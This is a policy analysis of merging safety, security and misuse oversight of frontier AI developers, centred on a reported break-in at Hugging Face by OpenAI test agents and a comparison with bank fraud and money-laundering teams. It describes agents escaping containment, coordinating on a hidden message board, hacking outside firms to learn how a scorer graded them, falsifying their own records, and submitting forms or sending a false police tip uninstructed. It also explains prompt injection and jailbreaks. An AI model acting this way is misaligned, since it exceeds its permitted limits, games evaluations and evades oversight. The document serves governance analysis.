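# Merging Safety, Security and Misuse Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

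## The three kinds of risk and what merging their oversight would mean

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws, government guidance and the companies' own policies give them duties about three kinds of risk. Safety risk is the risk that a model causes harm by acting in ways that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. Security risk is the risk that an attacker steals, alters or hijacks a model, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the developer's systems. Misuse risk is the risk that a user gets a model to help with a harmful act.

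In the summer of 2026 several of these companies disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Such an event is both a failure of the model's behaviour and a break-in. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to cover all three risks with one monitoring regime, meaning the rules and bodies for detecting, recording, reporting, investigating and acting on risky events.

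### One example of each

One plain example of safety risk involves a US visa form. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had told a model to fill out a practice copy of the form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form instead. It did this in May and again in August. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications in all and processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this.

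Theft of a model's weights is the simplest security case. An intruder who copies the weights from a developer's servers can remove the model's safeguards and run it elsewhere, out of the developer's sight. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) lists model theft among attacks on AI, along with data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.

An example of misuse is a criminal who uses a model to help create a biological weapon. The harmful purpose comes from the user, who may hold an ordinary account, and the developer's systems may be intact.

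Security practice is much older than practice in managing safety or misuse risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that writes technical standards, issued its first guide to handling computer-security incidents in 1991, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By contrast, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

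### Source and target

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), precisely distinguished safety from security in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

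The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. President Trump ordered the change at the end of September 2026 and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). US documents on advanced AI have mostly used the new term since then, but the order covers all AI, and some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). An "SI agent" in a federal document therefore means an AI agent.

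The central term in the guidance is the control incident. It has three parts:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit, by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in oversight.

An agent that breaks its limits has caused a control incident even if this happens entirely inside the developer's own network and harms no outsider.

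NIST, NSA and CISA compare this with the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that, without lawful authority, endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, and imminent threats of such violations. According to the agencies, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

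A single event can be both, since one term describes where an event starts and the other describes what it affects. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But many control incidents would involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

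The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. For example, if an agent tries to open a connection to the internet and a firewall stops it, the operator learns that only the firewall prevented the connection.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is hostile text that someone has planted where a model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. An agent booking a flight might read an instruction on a travel site to forward the customer's passwords, and obey it. NIST, NSA and CISA count this action as instructed because an adversary directed it, even though the customer never wanted it. They treat a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built in) the same way. Neither a prompt injection nor a backdoor can be the primary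 cause of a control incident.

The rule has a practical logic, though the agencies do not state it. If an injection caused the event, the remedy is to filter what the agent reads and limit what it can access, and there is a culprit to look for. If nobody instructed the agent, the developer has to examine the agent's training and containment. But the two kinds of event can look identical at first. An engineer who finds a strange form submission in a log may need days to learn whether planted text caused it.

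Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they fit two kinds of risk, security and misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that a user writes to get a model past its safeguards. Defeating a safeguard is a form of attack, and Raunak and Cihon class adversarial inputs as attacks on AI. It is usually also misuse, because the user usually wants help that is forbidden. It is not a control incident, because the model is acting on the user's instructions. One company might send the case to the security staff who patch weaknesses, while another might send it to the abuse team that closes accounts.

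There are ways to divide the field other than by source and target. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon separated attacks on AI from "AI-induced incidents", in which AI does the harm, and put both misuse and malfunction in the second group. The October definition separates misuse from malfunction, because a user directs misuse whereas nobody directs a malfunction. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, sorts incidents by intention, separating data poisoning and model extraction from user error and unauthorised decisions.

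Each of these schemes puts some events in odd categories. For example, Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but they classify training an uncensored copy of a model from its outputs as misuse, even though both give a hostile actor much the same model.

NIST published the workshop's findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, states that more than 400 people attended and that the workshop covered attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report therefore covers all three kinds of risk. The listed follow-up work includes a revision of NIST's cybersecurity guide, new resources for model developers, and a clearer split of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

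### How a monitoring regime works

First, a person or program has to notice the event. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that the volume of data is so large that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA advise against relying on such monitors alone, Johnson reports, and want developers to open channels for outsiders to report trouble. Detection can be slow. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard of it in early October.

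The developer then records what happened and preserves the logs, ideally in a form that neither an intruder nor an agent can alter. A good record includes near misses, so the developer can repair a control that repeatedly almost fails before it fails.

The developer then reports the event, which means formally notifying a designated public authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Lawmakers have to set a reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which the duty to report begins. A high threshold excludes near misses, while a low one may bring in more reports than the authority can read.

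Somebody must also sort the events by severity and kind so that each reaches people who can deal with it. Severity is unsettled even within one kind, because the October guidance leaves incident severity scores to future work. Sorting by kind depends on facts that may emerge only during the investigation, when staff reconstruct what the agents or the intruder did and look for the root cause. The first label is often a guess, so a workable regime needs a way to change it.

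The last step is to correct or punish. Correction might mean repairing the test environment and checking the repair before any agent runs again. Punishment might mean fining the developer or prosecuting a user or intruder who broke the law. NIST, NSA and CISA cover correction in some detail, but their practices are voluntary and carry no penalties.

### Five levels of merger

"Merging oversight" can mean joining duties at any of five places, and an argument for joining them at one may be weak at another.

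| Level | What the merger joins | What can stay separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company team | Staff, tools and logs for all three risks | Every duty to the outside world |
| Definition and form | One legal term and one set of questions | The authorities that receive the form |
| Filing channel | One address where the company files once | Definitions, and the authorities that read the filing |
| Supervisor | One authority that checks how the company handles all three | Forms, deadlines and specialist departments |
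| Enforcement | One body that penalises failures of every kind | Day-to-day supervision |

A company can merge its own risk management while its regulators stay separate. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft advice that organisations pool their information on cybersecurity, privacy, supply-chain and AI risks so that executives can compare them. The advice does not change the outside authorities. Some banks have similarly combined their fraud and anti-money-laundering teams.

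Definitions and reporting channels can just as easily be merged separately. The old definition of a cybersecurity incident covers both a break-in and a breach of an acceptable use policy, without appointing a single supervisor for both. The federal government is now trying the reverse for AI. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The control incident would remain a separate, narrow category within that broad channel.

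A merged channel also lets a developer report an event before deciding whether it concerns safety, security or misuse, and leave that question to officials. With three separate channels, the developer has to decide first in order to know where to file.

Actual examples of merging at the upper two levels are hard to find in AI, so the examples here are hypothetical. A single national AI regulator, as some have proposed, would merge oversight at the level of the supervisor, but it could still keep a different form and deadline for each risk. A legislature could also keep three supervisors and let one prosecutor bring cases based on the findings of all of them.

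### The case for each side

The first argument for merging oversight is that one incident can involve all three kinds of risk. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks an agent and sends it to rob one company, and the agent then breaks into a second without being told to. The jailbreak and the robbery are misuse, the second break-in is a safety failure, and both companies have suffered a security breach. The same logs hold evidence of all three, but three separate teams would each see only part of it. Three authorities would also each want a report from engineers who are still trying to stop the agent. Duplicate filing is already a familiar complaint in cybersecurity. The US national cyber director has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting new incident-reporting rules to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident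 reporting* (2026). Separate bodies can also leave gaps in oversight. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face break-in exposed deep flaws both in the developers' cybersecurity and in the structures that regulate AI.

The case for keeping oversight separate is that each kind of incident requires different work once it is discovered. Tracing an intruder through a network, judging whether a chemistry question is dangerous and working out why a trained model ignored its limits are separate skills, and few people have more than one. Deadlines differ too. According to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, coming rules will give federal contractors 72 hours to report a cyber breach. A developer may need weeks to establish that nobody instructed an agent, while a user who is planning an attack may need to be reported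 by telephone within the hour. Reports also differ in how confidential they need to be: a security report can describe a hole that is still open, a misuse report can name a private person who has done nothing illegal, and a safety report is most useful when other developers can read it. Legal powers are perhaps the hardest to combine, since police can search and arrest while NIST can only advise. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew could be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Engineers have a reason to write less down if they know that the office collecting reports of near misses can also punish them.

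## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California and the EU both had laws about serious AI incidents, but it was unclear whether either covered this one. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

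### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and on an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It had trained the internal model for persistence and for work alongside other agents. OpenAI says its staff had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

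Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

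OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR's finding is a little different. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

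### From the first warning to the public notice

OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages to each other, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July.

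The agents left their test environment again within days. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the server processes that deliver Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and keys for the company's production systems. OpenAI estimates that they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

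Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and shut it down on its own, KQED reports. It announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to connect them to the break-in. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own breach. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents were probably involved only that day, a week after the break-in ended and eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the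 research model on 25 July.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the May warning. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's response to the incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting decisions. The outside evidence on how the agents behaved is therefore fairly good, but the account of why OpenAI let the tests continue comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

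### How the event looks to each party

For OpenAI, this was a control failure. Its staff had told the models to hack, but only inside the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The break-in fits the federal definition of a control incident, which is based on uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits.

For Hugging Face, the incident was a security breach. An intruder was inside its servers, and the company had to find and close the entry point and replace its credentials, whether the intruder was a person or a program. OpenAI suffered a security breach too, since the agents had taken over parts of its research infrastructure. Other companies were less affected. The agents used a customer's account at one unnamed firm to store files, and they broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud-computing company, without compromising Modal's own platform.

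OpenAI's own staff had started the test, so no user misused anything. But the filters OpenAI had switched off were meant to prevent misuse, and OpenAI believes the guardrails it applies to paying customers would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is a good argument for sharing tools inside a company, since software that a misuse team built to monitor customers could also have caught a safety failure in the laboratory.

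### What each regime required

| Regime | Duty | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | Report critical safety incidents | Actual harm, or deception by the model that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Officials placed the event below the threshold |
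| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | The same | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Neither law takes effect until the start of 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act) | Report serious incidents | Lawyers disagree on whether it covers this event | Without undue delay | AI Office | OpenAI notified the office, which found its documents insufficient; the Commission opened an investigation |
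| US federal law | No clear duty to report | None | None | None | A senator sent OpenAI questions |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

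The European case is still developing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had also gained access to outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to leading developers in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

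On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the two had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before it sent its requests. Officials have publicly confirmed the requests but have not named the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These subjects relate to all three kinds of risk, and one supervisor was able to ask about them together.

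Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the duty to report probably doesn't apply, because the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It is also unclear whether the break-in was serious enough to report, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta 2026) points out that the guidance is not binding. The question was still open when Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November.

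Scrutiny in Washington came only after the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The main federal hacking law is of little use here because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

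### Three smaller incidents

Another OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, and then it emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared early findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. Fischer and Presta count the month from the discovery, so the full delay was longer if OpenAI did not spot the breach at once. Because the affected party was a foreign government, a report to a regulator in California or Brussels would not by itself have reached the people running the portal.

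Anthropic's model submitted visa forms to the US State Department without breaking in, since the website accepts forms from the public. A regime that covered only security breaches would probably have missed the case. Anthropic disclosed the submissions in October, about five months after the first and about two months after the second. It had evidently either missed the May submission or failed to fix its cause, since it happened again.

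Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police about two months after it was sent in July, and the police heard perhaps a week or two later. The case is also close to misuse. A false tip is misuse if a user orders it, but a safety failure if a model sends it without instruction. An officer who receives the tip cannot tell which it is, and a company team that looks only for abusive customers could overlook a tip that a model sent without instruction.

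A shorter reporting deadline would have made a large difference in the Medicare case and a small one in the police case. A deadline helps only once the developer knows what its model has done.

### Separate regimes or high thresholds

If the separation of regimes caused these gaps, there should be evidence that a duty failed because the event fell between two laws, or that one office held information that another needed. The alternative explanation is that the laws set their thresholds too high, in which case merging the authorities would not close the gaps.

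California fits the second explanation better. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the break-in against the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions arguable and the last the hardest to meet.

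They wrote in July, before METR reported that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That finding makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, although they were mainly trying to fool the test's scorer. It does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe rose. Merging the Office of Emergency Services with a cybersecurity agency would not change any of these conditions.

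One statement suggests that separation mattered in California too. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state apparently saw the break-in as at least partly a cybersecurity matter, which its AI safety law therefore need not cover. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI did notify the regulator in Europe. It may have done so out of caution, so this is weak evidence that the broader definition led to the report. California could also close the gap without a merger by adding a category for models that enter outsiders' systems without permission.

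The European regime already has one office and one reporting duty, but that does not help much if companies are unsure which events they must report. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

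The strongest evidence that separation did harm comes from inside OpenAI. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in May. In early July the incident responders dealt with a compromised service, and the leaders in charge of detection and response did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. If those leaders had had both sets of facts, they might have kept the tests closed on 7 July. But on 27 June responders did connect the suspicious activity with the message board and the test, and the on-call staff still let the run continue, so OpenAI also needed a rule for when to stop. It now plans to centralise its incident response and is separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

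If there had been a common filing channel, OpenAI might have known where to send its notice and not written to a public inbox in Australia. A common channel might also have helped officials share warnings. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a warning could stay in one state agency when federal officials needed it. Governments can fix both problems without creating a single supervisor.

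GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the AI governance research organisation published on 18 September 2026, uses the Hugging Face break-in as its main example of what is wrong with current rules. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
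3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

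None of the seven recommendations is for governments to combine authorities. The first two would widen what counts as reportable, and the others concern the quality of investigation and what happens afterwards. This supports the threshold explanation only moderately, because the brief is meant to improve existing reporting rules and does not compare ways of organising regulators. GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

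A near-miss rule might have alerted an authority before the break-in, depending on its deadline. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the compromise of its internal service, which it discovered on 5 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Under the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, it would have been due on 8 July, which would have given an authority three days before the break-in began to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests. That is very little time for an office that had never handled such a case. A report of what the internal team saw in late May would have given the authority about six weeks.

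## Fraud and money-laundering teams in banks

OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response after a case in which several of its teams each saw part of the problem. Banks have been trying a similar merger for about 25 years. A large bank usually has separate teams for fraud and anti-money-laundering (AML), and the two often investigate the same criminals. Bankers call merging these teams FRAML.

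### Why banks have two teams

Fraud costs a bank money directly, because the bank often has to cover the loss when thieves take over accounts, forge cheques or trick customers into sending payments. *Financial crime and fraud in the age of cybersecurity* (Hasham, Joshi and Mikkelsen, 2019) cites an estimate that institutions lose nearly three dollars for every dollar of fraud, including associated costs. A bank would therefore want a fraud team even if no law required one.

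Money laundering means disguising the origin of criminal money, often by moving it through a series of accounts. Banks can profit from it, because launderers bring in large deposits and pay fees, so governments have to require anti-money-laundering work by law. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require banks to have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training, independent testing and ongoing checks on customers.

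The bank must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts that prompt it, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

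| | Fraud team | AML team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A payment or login that looks wrong, or a customer's complaint | Activity that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect is criminal or has no lawful purpose |
| Deadline | Seconds to hours, before the money leaves | Generally 30 days in the US |
| Data | Devices, locations, speed of payments, failed logins | The customer's background, counterparties and past transactions |
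| Measure of success | Losses avoided, efficiency | Compliance with the law |
| Staff | Part of the bank's business operations | Compliance staff who are independent of the business |
| Contact with the customer | Often telephones to check a payment | Must keep the report secret |

*Where fraud meets compliance*, by Beaumier and Reese, lists most of these differences. Beaumier and Reese work for Protiviti, a consultancy that advises banks on compliance, and they regard the list as a "legacy mindset" that careful design can overcome. Independence is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Compliance staff are supposed to check the bank's operations from outside, and fraud staff usually belong to those operations, so a manager who ran both teams would be checking work they were responsible for.

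### One payment, two investigations

Suppose a caller persuades a retired teacher to move $9,000 to a "safe" account by claiming to work for her bank. The account belongs to another customer of the bank, a student who lets strangers use it for a fee. Bankers call such a person a money mule and the account a mule account, because it is used to pass on stolen money. Within an hour, the $9,000 has gone to three accounts abroad.

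The fraud team's best chance to prevent the loss is in the first few minutes. Its software may flag the payment because the teacher has never paid this person before and the amount is far above her usual payments. The team can then hold the payment and telephone her. If she doesn't realise what has happened until the next morning, the team tries to recall the money, blocks the student's account and decides whether to refund her, after which it can close the case.

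The AML team starts from the student's account. Its software raises an alert because the money went in and out quickly. An investigator may reach the alert days or weeks later, compare the payment with what the student told the bank about their income, and look at who else has paid into the account. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a SAR, which may help the police connect the student with other mules.

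Each team has information that the other needs. An AML investigator who hasn't seen the teacher's complaint sees an unexplained transfer between two local customers, which might be a loan or payment for a car. The fraud team doesn't know that the student received four similar payments last month unless it has the account history. In the past, fraud investigators were unlikely to know that their AML colleagues were investigating the same person, according to Genpact's *When it comes to anti-money laundering and anti-fraud, together is better*.

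The teams can also interfere with each other's work. The fraud team wants to block the student's account at once, while the AML investigator may prefer to watch it for a few days to see where the money goes. A fraud officer who knows about the SAR could accidentally reveal it when phoning the student.

AML monitoring sometimes fails to produce an alert. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, used rules meant for wire transfers to monitor payments through Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. Incoming payments triggered an alert only if at least two transfers totalled $10,000 or more within five business days. FinCEN pointed out that Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. One victim's payments could therefore trigger an alert only if they reached the full 30-day limit within five business days.

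### Degrees of joining

The least disruptive step is to share data, either by letting each team search the other's records or by having both use one database. The teams keep their own cases, deadlines and managers. The AML investigator can now find the teacher's complaint, but only if they think to look for it.

A shared case file puts the complaint, the blocked payment, the anti-money-laundering alert and the student's account history in one place, so staff don't have to search for them. But anyone who opens the file can see everything in it, so the bank has to restrict access to any mention of a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the staff who telephone customers may not need to know about.

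A bank can go further and give one investigator both jobs. This removes the handover between teams, so the teacher has to tell her story only once. But the investigator then has fraud work that must happen within minutes and AML work that needs a careful written record within a month. The fraud work is likely to come first, and on a busy day the AML work may not get done.

Finally, the bank can put one executive in charge of both teams. That person can move staff between them and settle disputes, such as whether to block the student's account or keep watching it. The executive also controls both budgets, so AML work will probably suffer if the bank judges the executive mainly by fraud losses.

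The three models in Hasham and colleagues' 2019 account for the consultancy McKinsey also included cybersecurity. In the collaborative model, the cybersecurity, fraud and financial-crime teams cooperated but kept their own roles and reporting. Most banks used this model at the time, according to a summary by Ciobanu. Regulators were familiar with it, but it could leave gaps or overlaps between the teams. The partially integrated model brought cybersecurity and fraud closer together, and the unified model joined all three.

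The partially integrated model leaves AML out. Cybersecurity and fraud staff both have to stop attacks as they happen, so they may have more in common with each other than with AML staff, who write reports for the authorities.

Beaumier and Reese now describe five stages, from minimal cooperation to a single platform that monitors customers in real time. A chief financial crimes officer takes over at the fourth stage, after the bank has at least linked its alerts and case files. The third stage would be enough to solve the problem in the teacher's case, where neither team knew what the other had found.

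### Evidence from consultants and vendors

Much of the published case for FRAML comes from companies that sell software or advice for it. Beaumier and Reese, consultants who favour merging, report that banks and insurers tried to merge the functions in the early 2000s, often without success, and that in the mid-2010s the idea was still mostly an aspiration outside a handful of larger institutions. They blame differences in culture, conflicting performance measures, old technology and managers who did not want to give up authority. Their account is believable because they have little reason to exaggerate past failures, but they neither count the attempts nor name the institutions, so readers cannot check why any particular merger failed.

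They believe the case for joining the teams has become stronger in the last three or four years, partly because instant payments allow fraud and laundering to happen almost at the same time, a point they take from a 2025 Moody's study. In the example of the student's account, the money is abroad by the time a separate AML team opens its alert.

The most specific figures on savings come from a study of mid-sized US banks and credit unions by Celent, a research firm, and Hawk, which sells FRAML software. Half of the institutions that had already integrated their fraud and AML work reported saving more than $5 million a year, according to RegTech Analyst's *Why fraud and AML convergence boosts ROI* (2025). Those just starting expected to save up to $5 million over five years, and 41% predicted savings of $1 million to $5 million as integration progressed.

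These figures are weak evidence. RegTech Analyst gives no sample size, so "half" could mean a handful of banks, and the banks were reporting their own savings. Many banks in the first group also say they save more in one year than the second group expects to save in five, which is a surprisingly large gap, though perhaps the early adopters were larger. Above all, savings do not show that a merged team catches more criminals, since a bank could save $5 million by employing fewer investigators.

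Regulators have encouraged cooperation, which is a more modest aim than merger. Genpact quotes FinCEN as expecting "communication and collaboration" among a bank's AML, business, fraud prevention and cybersecurity units. A bank could meet that expectation by sharing data. Beaumier and Reese also cite the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority as a sign that governments want more coordination. None of this evidence measures whether joined teams do better.

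Enforcement cases provide more independent evidence, because prosecutors and regulators can obtain internal emails and have no product to sell. But these cases cover only banks where something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often separate teams work well.

### JPMorgan and Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying some investors with money from others. From 1986 until his arrest in December 2008, he ran it almost entirely through linked accounts at JPMorgan Chase and the banks that became part of it. JPMorgan admitted the facts in a deferred prosecution agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014). The bank forfeited $1.7 billion, and prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after two years if it complied. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) noted that commentators debated whether the bank's conduct was wilful.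 That debate concerns the legal label, since the bank agreed not to contradict the facts.

Several parts of the bank had noticed something odd. In the 1990s, private bankers saw Madoff and a very rich client send tens of millions of dollars in a circle almost every day, but they never told the anti-money-laundering staff. Another bank that handled some of these payments could find no legitimate purpose for them, so it filed a suspicious activity report and closed Madoff's account in about 1996. JPMorgan's predecessor knew of the closure but only made the client repay the interest that the payments had cost it. Madoff then moved his accounts from the other bank to JPMorgan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the circular payments reached about $6.8 billion in December 2001 alone.

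The AML staff also had a chance to catch the fraud in January 2007. Their software flagged $757.2 million of incoming payments in one day, 27 times the daily average over the previous 90 days. The investigators tried to open the bank's file on Madoff's business and got an error message. They looked at his firm's website and closed the alert, noting that the activity did not seem unusual for the account. In July 2008 they closed a second alert in the same way.

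In June 2007, the chief risk officer of JPMorgan's investment bank refused a request from London traders that would have raised the bank's exposure to Madoff above $1 billion. The same day, a colleague mentioned speculation that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The risk officer later capped the exposure at $250 million. Nobody passed these concerns to the anti-money-laundering staff.

On 16 October 2008, a JPMorgan analyst in London wrote a long memo explaining that the bank could not verify Madoff's trades or confirm that the assets existed. The bank's head of anti-money-laundering in London read the memo and, on 29 October, reported Madoff to Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency because the returns appeared "too good to be true". Meanwhile, the traders were withdrawing the bank's own money from funds that invested with Madoff. They cut its position from about $369 million to $81 million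 that autumn, and JPMorgan eventually lost about $40 million when it might have lost $250 million.

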